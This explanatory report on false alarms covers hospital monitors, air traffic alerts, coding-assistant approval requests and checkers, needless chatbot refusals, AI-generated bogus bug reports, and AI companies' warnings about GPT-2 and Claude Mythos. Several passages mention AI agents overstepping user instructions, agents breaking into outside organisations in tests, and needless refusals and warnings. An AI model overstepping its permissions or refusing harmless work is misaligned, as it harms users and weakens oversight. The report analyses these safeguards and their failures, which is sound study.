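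Bonafide and colleagues then looked at alarms that sounded when no nurse or doctor was in the room and that could have signaled a threat to life. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the alarms needing no action that the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier alarms needing no action | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters within | 90% within |
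|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly across the board after many earlier alarms. On the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms about as quickly after 80 earlier alarms as after a handful, but the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer. It looks more as if the ward nurses sorted the alarms, or something occasionally kept them away for a long time, than as if their attention had dulled in general. However, only 58 alarms fell into this group, and they probably came from very few children.

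Workload is the obvious alternative explanation. A nurse who is busy with another patient will respond slowly whatever the history of alarms. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. Slow responses could also cause needless alarms, because a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until somebody fixes it. If a nurse is busy for two hours, needless alarms pile up during that time, and the next response will probably be slow too.

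Some of the delay may also have been good judgement. A nurse who has just reattached a wriggling baby's sensor for the third time has reason to think the next alarm means it has come loose again. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports on later research by Bonafide and colleagues, which linked response times to the severity of the child's condition, the number of patients per nurse, fatigue, and how long the nurse had been working. Severity is a good reason for response times to vary, but fatigue is not.

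The hospital study measured a slower response, which reduces protection when an alarm matters. It did not establish that earlier alarms caused the delay, and it couldn't show whether any child came to harm, because so few of the alarms required anyone to intervene. A similar study of adults after orthopaedic surgery, which Bonafide and colleagues cite, also found slower responses to the patients with the most alarms. That makes the pattern more credible, but workload could still explain the delay in both studies.

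### Air traffic controllers who act before the alarm

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. Investigators have partly blamed some collisions on controllers having heard too many false alerts. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looks for this effect in the records of 495 alerts. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres.

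The study found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts were ignoring true ones, and they responded no more slowly. They did take no action on more alerts, but that is the right response to a false alert. A conference version of the research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and adds that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

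Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, which is probably the most important difference from the hospital. A controller constantly watches a radar screen showing the same aircraft the computer is tracking. The alert usually concerns something the controller already knows about, so checking it takes almost no effort. A nurse outside the room knows very little. In the children's hospital, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to walk there to find out more.

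The students in Dixon's study could also check their gauge, and false alarms still slowed them badly. But the gauge was hard to read, and they had to do a joystick task at the same time. Being able to check helps most when people have already checked before the alarm sounds.

The exceptions among the controllers fit this explanation. When the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the computer to detect conflicts but complied less with its alerts. Wickens and colleagues recommend improving the alerts for those conflicts and leaving the rest of the system mostly unchanged.

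False alarms may weaken compliance more among pilots than among air traffic controllers. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that student pilots complied less with cockpit traffic alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms. A student flying a simulated aircraft can't give the surrounding traffic as much attention as a controller can.

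The alarms also differed in how often they were right. More than half of the controllers' alerts were true, whereas about one ward alarm in a hundred needed action. Ignoring a random conflict alert is therefore a serious risk, while ignoring a random ward alarm usually has no consequences. The controllers coped with a false alarm ratio of about one half, which doesn't show that professionals can tolerate any number of false alarms.

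Even that ratio is uncertain. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between aircraft en route and 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low were nuisance alerts. Their estimates depend partly on whether controllers responded, so an important alert that a tired controller ignored could be counted as a nuisance. This makes the method a poor way to find out whether controllers ignore important alerts.

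The comparison of centres also shares a weakness with the study of 17 storms, since five facilities provide only five false alarm ratios, none of them very low or very high. It could miss a modest cry-wolf effect, though probably not a large one. The researchers did measure protection itself, by checking whether true alerts went unanswered and whether aircraft got too close.

### Approval requests in coding assistants

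AI coding assistants now run commands on a programmer's computer, and some of those commands can delete files or leak passwords. One safeguard is to ask the user for permission before each one. Every request is in effect a warning that the command might do damage, and nearly all are needless.

Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%.

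A high approval rate proves very little by itself, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's comparison with plan approvals is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, so the same people do push back when a request seems worth thinking about. However, a plan also gives them far more to disagree with than a single command does.

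To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired a research company, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This comes as close to measuring alarm fatigue directly as any of the workplace studies, because the commands were known to be dangerous and the record shows whether the tester stopped them.

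It is still not quite an experiment on alarm fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned testers to see the command early or late. If it didn't, the people who had clicked through 50 requests may have been the faster and more careless workers. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so they might have read less carefully than a programmer whose own database is at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

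Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Cutting the number of requests might have raised the refusal rate from 5% to 17%, which is still far too low for a safeguard. Many testers may not have understood the commands, or may have trusted the assistant from the start.

Many users had meanwhile turned off some or all of the requests. By June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. These figures measure a loss of protection in real use, but the cause is an inference. Some users surely did this because they were tired of the requests, and others because they wanted the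 assistant to work unattended overnight.

Anthropic responded by taking most of the decisions away from the user. In "auto mode", a second AI model checks each risky action and blocks it if it looks destructive or goes beyond what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode was released as a trial in March 2026 and became available to all users in July. On 14 August it became the default for most individual and team subscribers.

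The checker blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the checker had allowed, so using both together would have caught 943, barely more than the checker alone. The checker's performance didn't decline over a long session.

Those numbers come from a company that was about to change its product and advertises the change as a way to get more work done. The test commands were "clearly dangerous", which may favour an automatic checker. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the assistant had gone too far, the checker missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 10% to 30%.

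Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, people who choose different modes probably do different work, and an AI model did the grading.

The change turns a problem of compliance, where users who get 200 requests a day may stop reading them, into one of reliance, where users who get none have to trust that nothing is wrong. If the checker misses something, there may be nobody looking. Anthropic concedes that the new mode is arguably a step backwards for people who had been reviewing every command carefully, and still recommends that they review important changes to live systems themselves. Dixon's experiment gives reason to wonder whether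 people do so after months without requests, and the published tests don't measure it.

### Needless refusals and warnings

An AI system can also raise a false alarm by refusing a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Answering the question but adding a long warning about violence would also be a false alarm.

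Testers can measure how often an AI tool refuses harmless requests in two ways, which can give very different results. They can write harmless requests that sound alarming and count the refusals, or they can sample ordinary use and count the harmless requests that the system blocked. The first method is good for comparing systems but is a poor guide to how often normal users are refused, because they rarely ask such questions.

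Anthropic used the second method for the checker in Claude Code, on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work. A quick first check, which is supposed to block anything doubtful, would have stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions. A slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged, and it cut the figure to 0.4%. The price was more misses. On the 52 real cases, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. (The first figure can't be an exact share of 52 cases, so it may come from averaging several runs.)

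As with the storm siren, a low false alarm rate can come with a high false alarm ratio. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the checker would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. The first check alone would have made about 850 mistaken blocks and 9 correct ones.

Five false alarms out of six would probably tire a person, but in auto mode a block goes first to the coding assistant, which usually tries a safer approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Most false alarms therefore use a little computing time and don't tire the user. Sending alarms to software first seems like a good general solution where it is possible, though it can't work for a warning that a human has to act on.

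A refusal in an ordinary chat reaches the user, who can't ignore it as they could a siren. People who meet too many needless refusals may switch to a less careful product, or stop believing the system when it warns of a real danger. Both effects are plausible, but the evidence is indirect. According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off. That is a customer's story in a product announcement, and it concerns approval requests, not refusals.

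To measure how much needless refusals weaken later protection, an AI company would have to compare similar users who had received different numbers of them, then see who left and who heeded the next justified warning. Companies have the records to do this, but until someone publishes such a comparison, the effect is only an inference.

Standing warnings have a simpler problem, which is that they don't change with the risk. Many chatbots display a notice under every answer saying that they can make mistakes. This is true, but the notice is the same under correct and invented answers, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. People will probably stop noticing it through habituation, and they would lose very little information by doing so.

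### False vulnerability reports and curl

For software maintainers, the alarms are reports of security flaws. Anyone can submit one, and the maintainers have to work out whether the flaw is real. AI tools have made it very easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

The best-known case is curl, a free program that many other programs and devices use to transfer data over the internet. The project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine flaws. Suppose a genuine flaw earns $1,000 and a report has a 1% chance of being right. Spending two days writing it wouldn't be worth the expected $10, but sending it makes sense if a chatbot can write it in a minute, even though the maintainers may need hours to show that it is wrong.

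Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, asked people submitting bug reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. The project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as saying that the project had to slow the flood of reports "in order not to drown". The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time.

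Stenberg's stated aim was to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms because nobody has to detect which reports came from a machine. Rejecting everything written with AI would also have thrown out good reports, since Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted ones that had led to corrections.

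But the bounty had also given people a reason to look for genuine flaws. Researchers who do this for a living may now spend their time on programs that pay. Stenberg said he hoped people would still report real vulnerabilities without a reward, but that he did not yet know whether they would.

The project reversed part of the change within weeks. When it ended the payments, it had also moved vulnerability reporting from HackerOne, a company that manages such reports, to a system on the code-hosting site GitHub. On 25 February Stenberg called that move a mistake, and on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, according to the website CoClaw.

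Curl's maintainers changed the terms on which people could send them reports. They didn't start ignoring reports, as a fatigued nurse might ignore a monitor, and none of this shows that they became complacent. The danger is that false alarms can lead an organisation to shut out some true ones, even if everyone there is as alert as ever.

That loss is also inferred. A fall in the number of reports would not demonstrate it, because ending the payments was meant to reduce reports. Testing for it would require counting the genuine flaws that people reported before and after January 2026, and checking how long each had been in the code before somebody found it. Even that comparison could easily miss the effect of ending the payments, because AI tools were getting better at finding real flaws during the same months.

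## AI companies' warnings about dangerous models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

AI companies also warn about their own products. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because people might misuse the full one. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Critics called both warnings exaggerated, and some expect people to take the next one less seriously as a result.

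### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, then a non-profit, trained it on 8 million web pages. Its writing was impressive for the time but unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half its samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

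OpenAI worried that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of the size, but held back the full model, the training data and the training code. The announcement didn't mention human extinction or machines escaping control.

OpenAI was also tentative about the decision, calling it an experiment and writing that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to limit how many did so at first, while the field discussed what to publish. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, in which it would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each.

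| 2019 | Largest version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and are a rough measure of its size.)

The evidence OpenAI gathered while holding back GPT-2 was mixed. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes research at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. This result was a reason for more caution, but OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it kept it from fewer and fewer people.

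OpenAI released the full model in November and reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI added that it couldn't know about every threat.

This is weak evidence about the full model, which the public didn't have yet, but better evidence about the version half its size, which had been public since August. Readers found that version's text almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 versus 6.91 on a ten-point scale). If GPT-2 had been about to cause a flood of fake news, some sign of it would probably have appeared by November. In hindsight the alarm about GPT-2 looks false, though it's hard to judge a warning that named no event or date.

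OpenAI's nine-month delay seems reasonable given what the company knew in February. It did little harm to society, though it kept researchers from checking the model for themselves. The better criticism is that the delay couldn't have provided much protection when so many other groups could build the same thing.

### How it became "too dangerous to release"

The press coverage was far less tentative. The Next Web, a technology news site, describes many reports on the day of the announcement about an AI too dangerous for its makers to release. OpenAI's representatives replied that they had never known the model to be dangerous but weren't sure that it was safe. Their concern was with text generators in general. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called one of the headlines "overwrought".

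The Next Web blames both OpenAI and the journalists. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, in an email that mixed the news about GPT-2 with a general discussion of when to publish AI models. One researcher complained that journalists had seen the large model's results but nobody he knew in the field had. The journalists' articles were often careful, but the headlines were not.

The headline had some basis. OpenAI had said it was withholding the model because of concerns about malicious use, and most people would shorten that to "too dangerous to release." But the short version leaves out what the danger was and that OpenAI was unsure about it. Nine months later, GPT-2 was freely available and no disaster had followed. That looks like a false alarm to someone who remembers only the headline, but someone who remembers OpenAI's uncertainty would learn very little from it.

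### Whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf

Critics cite GPT-2 as one example in a broader charge that AI safety advocates, who campaign for stronger protection against the dangers of AI, including human extinction, have cried wolf. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, described the problem while moderating a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024. He said the advocates had a crying-wolf problem because companies kept releasing systems, the world did not end, and people were starting to discount the predictions.

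That combines two claims, that the advocates' predictions have failed and that people now listen less. Roose gave no evidence for either on the panel, but the first is easier to check.

One defender of the advocates asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong, and received none that qualified. The search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the defender's followers were sympathetic to the cause. Still, critics had good reason to produce a failed prediction if they knew of one. The examples they usually cite are also not specific predictions that have failed. The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models set no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his estimate can't be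 shown wrong before 2043.

A harmless release is a false alarm only if somebody warned about that release. A calm summer doesn't refute a forecast that hurricanes will become more dangerous over the next twenty years. Similarly, fifty harmless chatbots are little evidence about a future system with abilities that none of them had.

Harmless releases do refute some claims. Suppose an advocate had said that every new large model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability of fifty harmless releases in a row would then have been about 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50), and the advocate should drop the claim. If the advocate had said 0.1%, the probability would have been about 95%, and the fifty releases would be almost no evidence against the claim. An advocate who gives no number can't be proved wrong either way, but also can't gain credibility from a good record.

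Defenders of the advocates also correctly distinguish proposing a precaution from predicting a disaster, a difference people often ignore. A city that requires sprinklers in hotels isn't predicting that any particular hotel will burn, and nobody accuses the fire department of raising a false alarm when a hotel doesn't burn. Likewise, a campaigner can want regulators to inspect large AI models while thinking that most of them are harmless.

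Although a proposed rule isn't a prediction, it implies that the danger is large enough to justify the burden, and that can be wrong. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed a category for models that could threaten human existence if their goals were seriously wrong. It would have begun at 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in training. Developers would have faced outside audits and strict security, and would have had to withdraw models that they couldn't prove trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that line, Llama 2-70B, for anyone to download.

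Even the defender who made the Twitter search concedes that this threshold was a mistake that adds to the impression of crying wolf. In this report's terms, the proposal was closer to an overreaction than to a false alarm, because the threshold was already visibly too low in 2023, when models above it were in wide use. The category ran up to 10^26 FLOP, so it also grouped together models that differed a thousandfold in the computing power behind them. Someone who hears that ordinary chatbots belong in a category of existential danger will reasonably question the judgment of the people who defined it.

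Listeners may well hear a call for regulation as a prediction of doom even when it isn't one, just as many people take "false alarm" to mean an unjustified warning. Campaigners can correct this by saying how likely they think the disaster is, but they may be reluctant, because a politician who hears "perhaps 2%" may do nothing.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, made a far more definite claim than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated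 tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) described it as a model the company thought too dangerous to release to the public. Headlines had said the same about GPT-2, but this time the description was nearly accurate. Anthropic had said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it first needed safeguards to block the most dangerous uses of such models.

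The claims were also easier to check. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that programmers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that is computed from a text and changes completely if anyone alters the text. The hash doesn't help attackers, but when Anthropic later reveals a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the company had those details in April.

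Many people suspected marketing anyway. Two days after the announcement, Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, argued that technology leaders had long talked up the dangers of their products and that fear was "the ultimate sales pitch". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who responded to damaging scientific findings by calling for more research. He wrote that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks.

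Those charges fit warnings about extinction and mass unemployment better than they fit Mythos. Anthropic was warning about something it said its model could already do, and patches can help against that threat in a way they can't against a vague future risk. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) raises a more useful objection. According to the article, OpenAI told a frightening story about an earlier model, GPT-4, in its system card, a company's document on a model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved, and omitting such help can make even a true story badly misleading.

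Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made the same point about Mythos. In his first response, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was probably not as dangerous as Anthropic said, and quoted a friend in cybersecurity who asked about the test conditions and what role people had played. But he thought Anthropic had shown admirable restraint. He mainly concluded that governments should oversee releases, because outsiders couldn't tell justified alarm from advertising.

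Marcus's second response, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, was harsher. He wrote that the test was easier than real life because Anthropic had turned off sandboxing, the barrier that keeps a program from reaching the rest of the computer. He added that free models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he still thought the demonstration showed a need for regulation.

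Other independent observers were less suspicious, including the programmer Simon Willison, who published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on the day of the announcement.

### What the outside tests found

Better evidence than first impressions came within days, when the UK government's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025.

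The AI Security Institute also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates industrial equipment. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, first test | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
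| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 16 | 22 | – |
| Cooling Tower, completed attacks | 0 of 10 | None | 3 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. Going from none to three on a network that no model had beaten before is more impressive. But nobody defended these networks or penalized the model for setting off security alerts. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

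Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took these tests as support for Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities. They support it only in part, because the institute used systems built to be broken into. The results are good evidence that the model can carry out an attack, but weaker evidence that it can find unknown flaws in software that experts have searched for decades.

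Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates these two skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests cover exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

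This counts against Marcus's claim that the model was only incrementally better. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, had argued something similar from a single test, where the score rose from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos. But if that test was CyberGym, which Anthropic used for the same comparison, the highest possible score is probably about 95%. Epoch AI found that roughly 5% of CyberGym's tasks don't describe the flaw well enough. On Newport's figures, avoidable failures would then have fallen by more than half, from about 28% of tasks to 12%. When models are already close to the highest possible score, even a big improvement adds few points. Some sceptics had also compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

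Marcus's point about sandboxing holds up better. One of the newer tests in the index leaves a browser's usual protections on, but the model passes if it can run its own code inside the sandbox, even if it doesn't escape.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and more searching would find more flaws even if the new tools were no better than the old ones.

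Free models might have found some of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small free models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. This gives Marcus some support, but recognising a flaw in a passage of code that someone has already picked out is far easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

The most sceptical assessment comes from curl, whose maintainers had stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January. They had already searched their code with several other AI tools when Mythos found one more flaw, which wasn't serious, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The false alarm ratio was 80%, but the maintainers still remarked on how few false alarms there were, and the internet company Cloudflare said much the same. The number of false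 alarms matters more than the ratio to a maintainer who has to read every report.

The warnings about Mythos's ability to build attacks were largely borne out. The warnings about its ability to find flaws were also true, but that ability was less new than it sounded. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mostly improved on those models by reporting fewer false positives and better judging which flaws were serious. The suggestion that well-defended systems were in immediate danger remained unproven.

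In June, Anthropic also warned that it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. The earliest date in that forecast is December 2026, so it is too soon to call the forecast wrong. Sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 came out without a cyber catastrophe, although AI companies' own agents broke into outside organisations during tests that summer.

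If no catastrophe comes, people will disagree about why, as they did after Y2K. The records should be better this time, because each flaw has a written entry and a fix, so researchers can study how serious it was and whether an attacker could have used it.

The restriction itself doesn't look like an overreaction given what Anthropic knew in April. The company knew of many real flaws that nobody had fixed yet, and it was sensible to give defenders a few months' head start. But everyone outside the chosen group had to wait for the same protection.

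### When the one who warns also sells the product

Anthropic stood to gain from its warning. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. By June the company was also selling Claude Security, which uses Anthropic's publicly available models to scan software for flaws. Customers who had read about Mythos were presumably more interested in this product.

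The financial evidence doesn't prove that the warning was a sales trick, though. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay that accuses some commentators on Mythos of substituting hype for analysis, quotes one of them as noting that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. That growth came before the announcement, so the warning can't have caused it. While growing that fast, Anthropic also gave up a lot of sales by keeping its best model from most customers. OpenAI had less to sell in 2019, although its GPT-2 announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for a job.

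A company that warns about a model for publicity may still be telling the truth, but its motive affects how much a listener should learn from the warning. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a company warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and, for publicity, 45% of the harmless ones. A warning then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 33%, so even the company's true warnings are hard to believe. If an outside tester also warns about 90% of dangerous models but only 9% of harmless ones, its warning alone raises the chance to 71%.

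The tester's advantage depends on its independence, so its verdict is worth less if the company chooses the models and sets the terms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report on the large models that underlie many AI products, identified this weakness in staged releases. Auditors who get early access from a company may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. The report proposed that a neutral board or federal auditors decide who gets early access.

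Project Glasswing had the weakness this proposal was meant to fix. Anthropic chose the partners and gave them free use of the model, and much of the praise for Mythos came from them. But some of that praise was measured. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model was as good as elite security researchers but hadn't found any new kinds of flaw. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

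The AI Security Institute is more independent, because it sells nothing and published the model's failures along with its successes, though it still needed access to a model that the public couldn't use. It also described the test conditions, including the absence of defenders. Marcus's friend had asked for such a description in April, and it let readers see which frightening claims the evidence supported.

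### Whether people now discount the warnings

None of this shows whether people listen less after an AI warning proves excessive, the other half of Roose's claim. Some people certainly do. Under Marcus's first article on Mythos, a reader asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2. Under the second, another reader recalled rumours in 2024 that a different OpenAI model was too dangerous to release, and called it a common trick for getting headlines. But people who comment on a sceptic's newsletter were probably sceptical to begin with.

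No published poll or experiment appears to isolate the effect of an earlier false alarm about AI. Repeated polls can show whether public worry is rising or falling, but not why. Between 2019 and 2026, AI went from writing text that described fires burning under water to breaking into simulated company networks, so worry could have risen throughout that period even if each exaggerated warning made people somewhat less worried than they would otherwise have been. As with flu vaccination in France after 2009, there is no comparison group that wasn't exposed to the earlier alarm.

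Experiments that show people a message about AI risk and measure only how worried they are immediately afterwards don't settle the question either. They can show whether a warning works, but not whether an earlier false warning made it less effective.

A simple experiment could test whether the GPT-2 warning makes people less likely to act on later ones. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read about the warning and what followed, and others to read about something unrelated. Everyone would then get the same new warning about a security flaw, and the researchers would record who installed the update. They could also vary who gave the new warning. If the GPT-2 story had damaged OpenAI's credibility, people should discount a warning from OpenAI but still listen to a government agency. If it had persuaded them that AI isn't very dangerous, they should discount both. Another group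 could read what OpenAI said in 2019 instead of the headline, which would show how much of the damage came from the headline's exaggeration.

Organisations' behaviour in 2026 shows little sign of a strong cry-wolf effect. Major software companies joined Project Glasswing despite the earlier warning about GPT-2, each partner began using the model heavily within weeks, and Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June. The jump in recorded vulnerabilities suggests that participants were searching their code, the protective action Anthropic had asked for.

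But these organisations could check the warning themselves. They had the model and free credits, and could see within days whether it found flaws in their own software, so they didn't have to trust Anthropic's record or even know about OpenAI's. A hospital or small business that only hears on the news that attacks are about to get worse can judge the warning only by its opinion of the people giving it. If false alarms about AI have made anyone complacent, it is most likely organisations like these, and researchers could test this by measuring how quickly they install security updates after each new warning.

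## Precautionary safeguards and pauses at AI companies

AI companies also take precautions in response to alarms about their own models. A safeguard uses computing power, delays releases and annoys customers whose harmless questions it blocks. If the feared harm never appears, managers have a reason to relax the safeguard, and sometimes they would be right to. They would be complacent only if they relaxed it more than the drop in danger justified.

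### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, used if-then rules. If a model became able to help people do something very dangerous, such as make a biological weapon, the company had to apply a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. The stricter level also applied if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was well below the threshold, so the policy could require protections for a model that had not been shown to be dangerous.

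In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI safety levels, ASL-3, although it had not determined whether the model needed it. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing while its latest model was still below the threshold, because it expected later models to come closer. The protections included classifiers, programs that read requests and answers in real time and block those that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model.

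In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its safeguards for models with "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

Precautions like these can prove unnecessary without having been overreactions. Anthropic said in advance that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Biology is therefore a good first test of what a company does when the feared harm does not appear.

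### A trial with 153 novices

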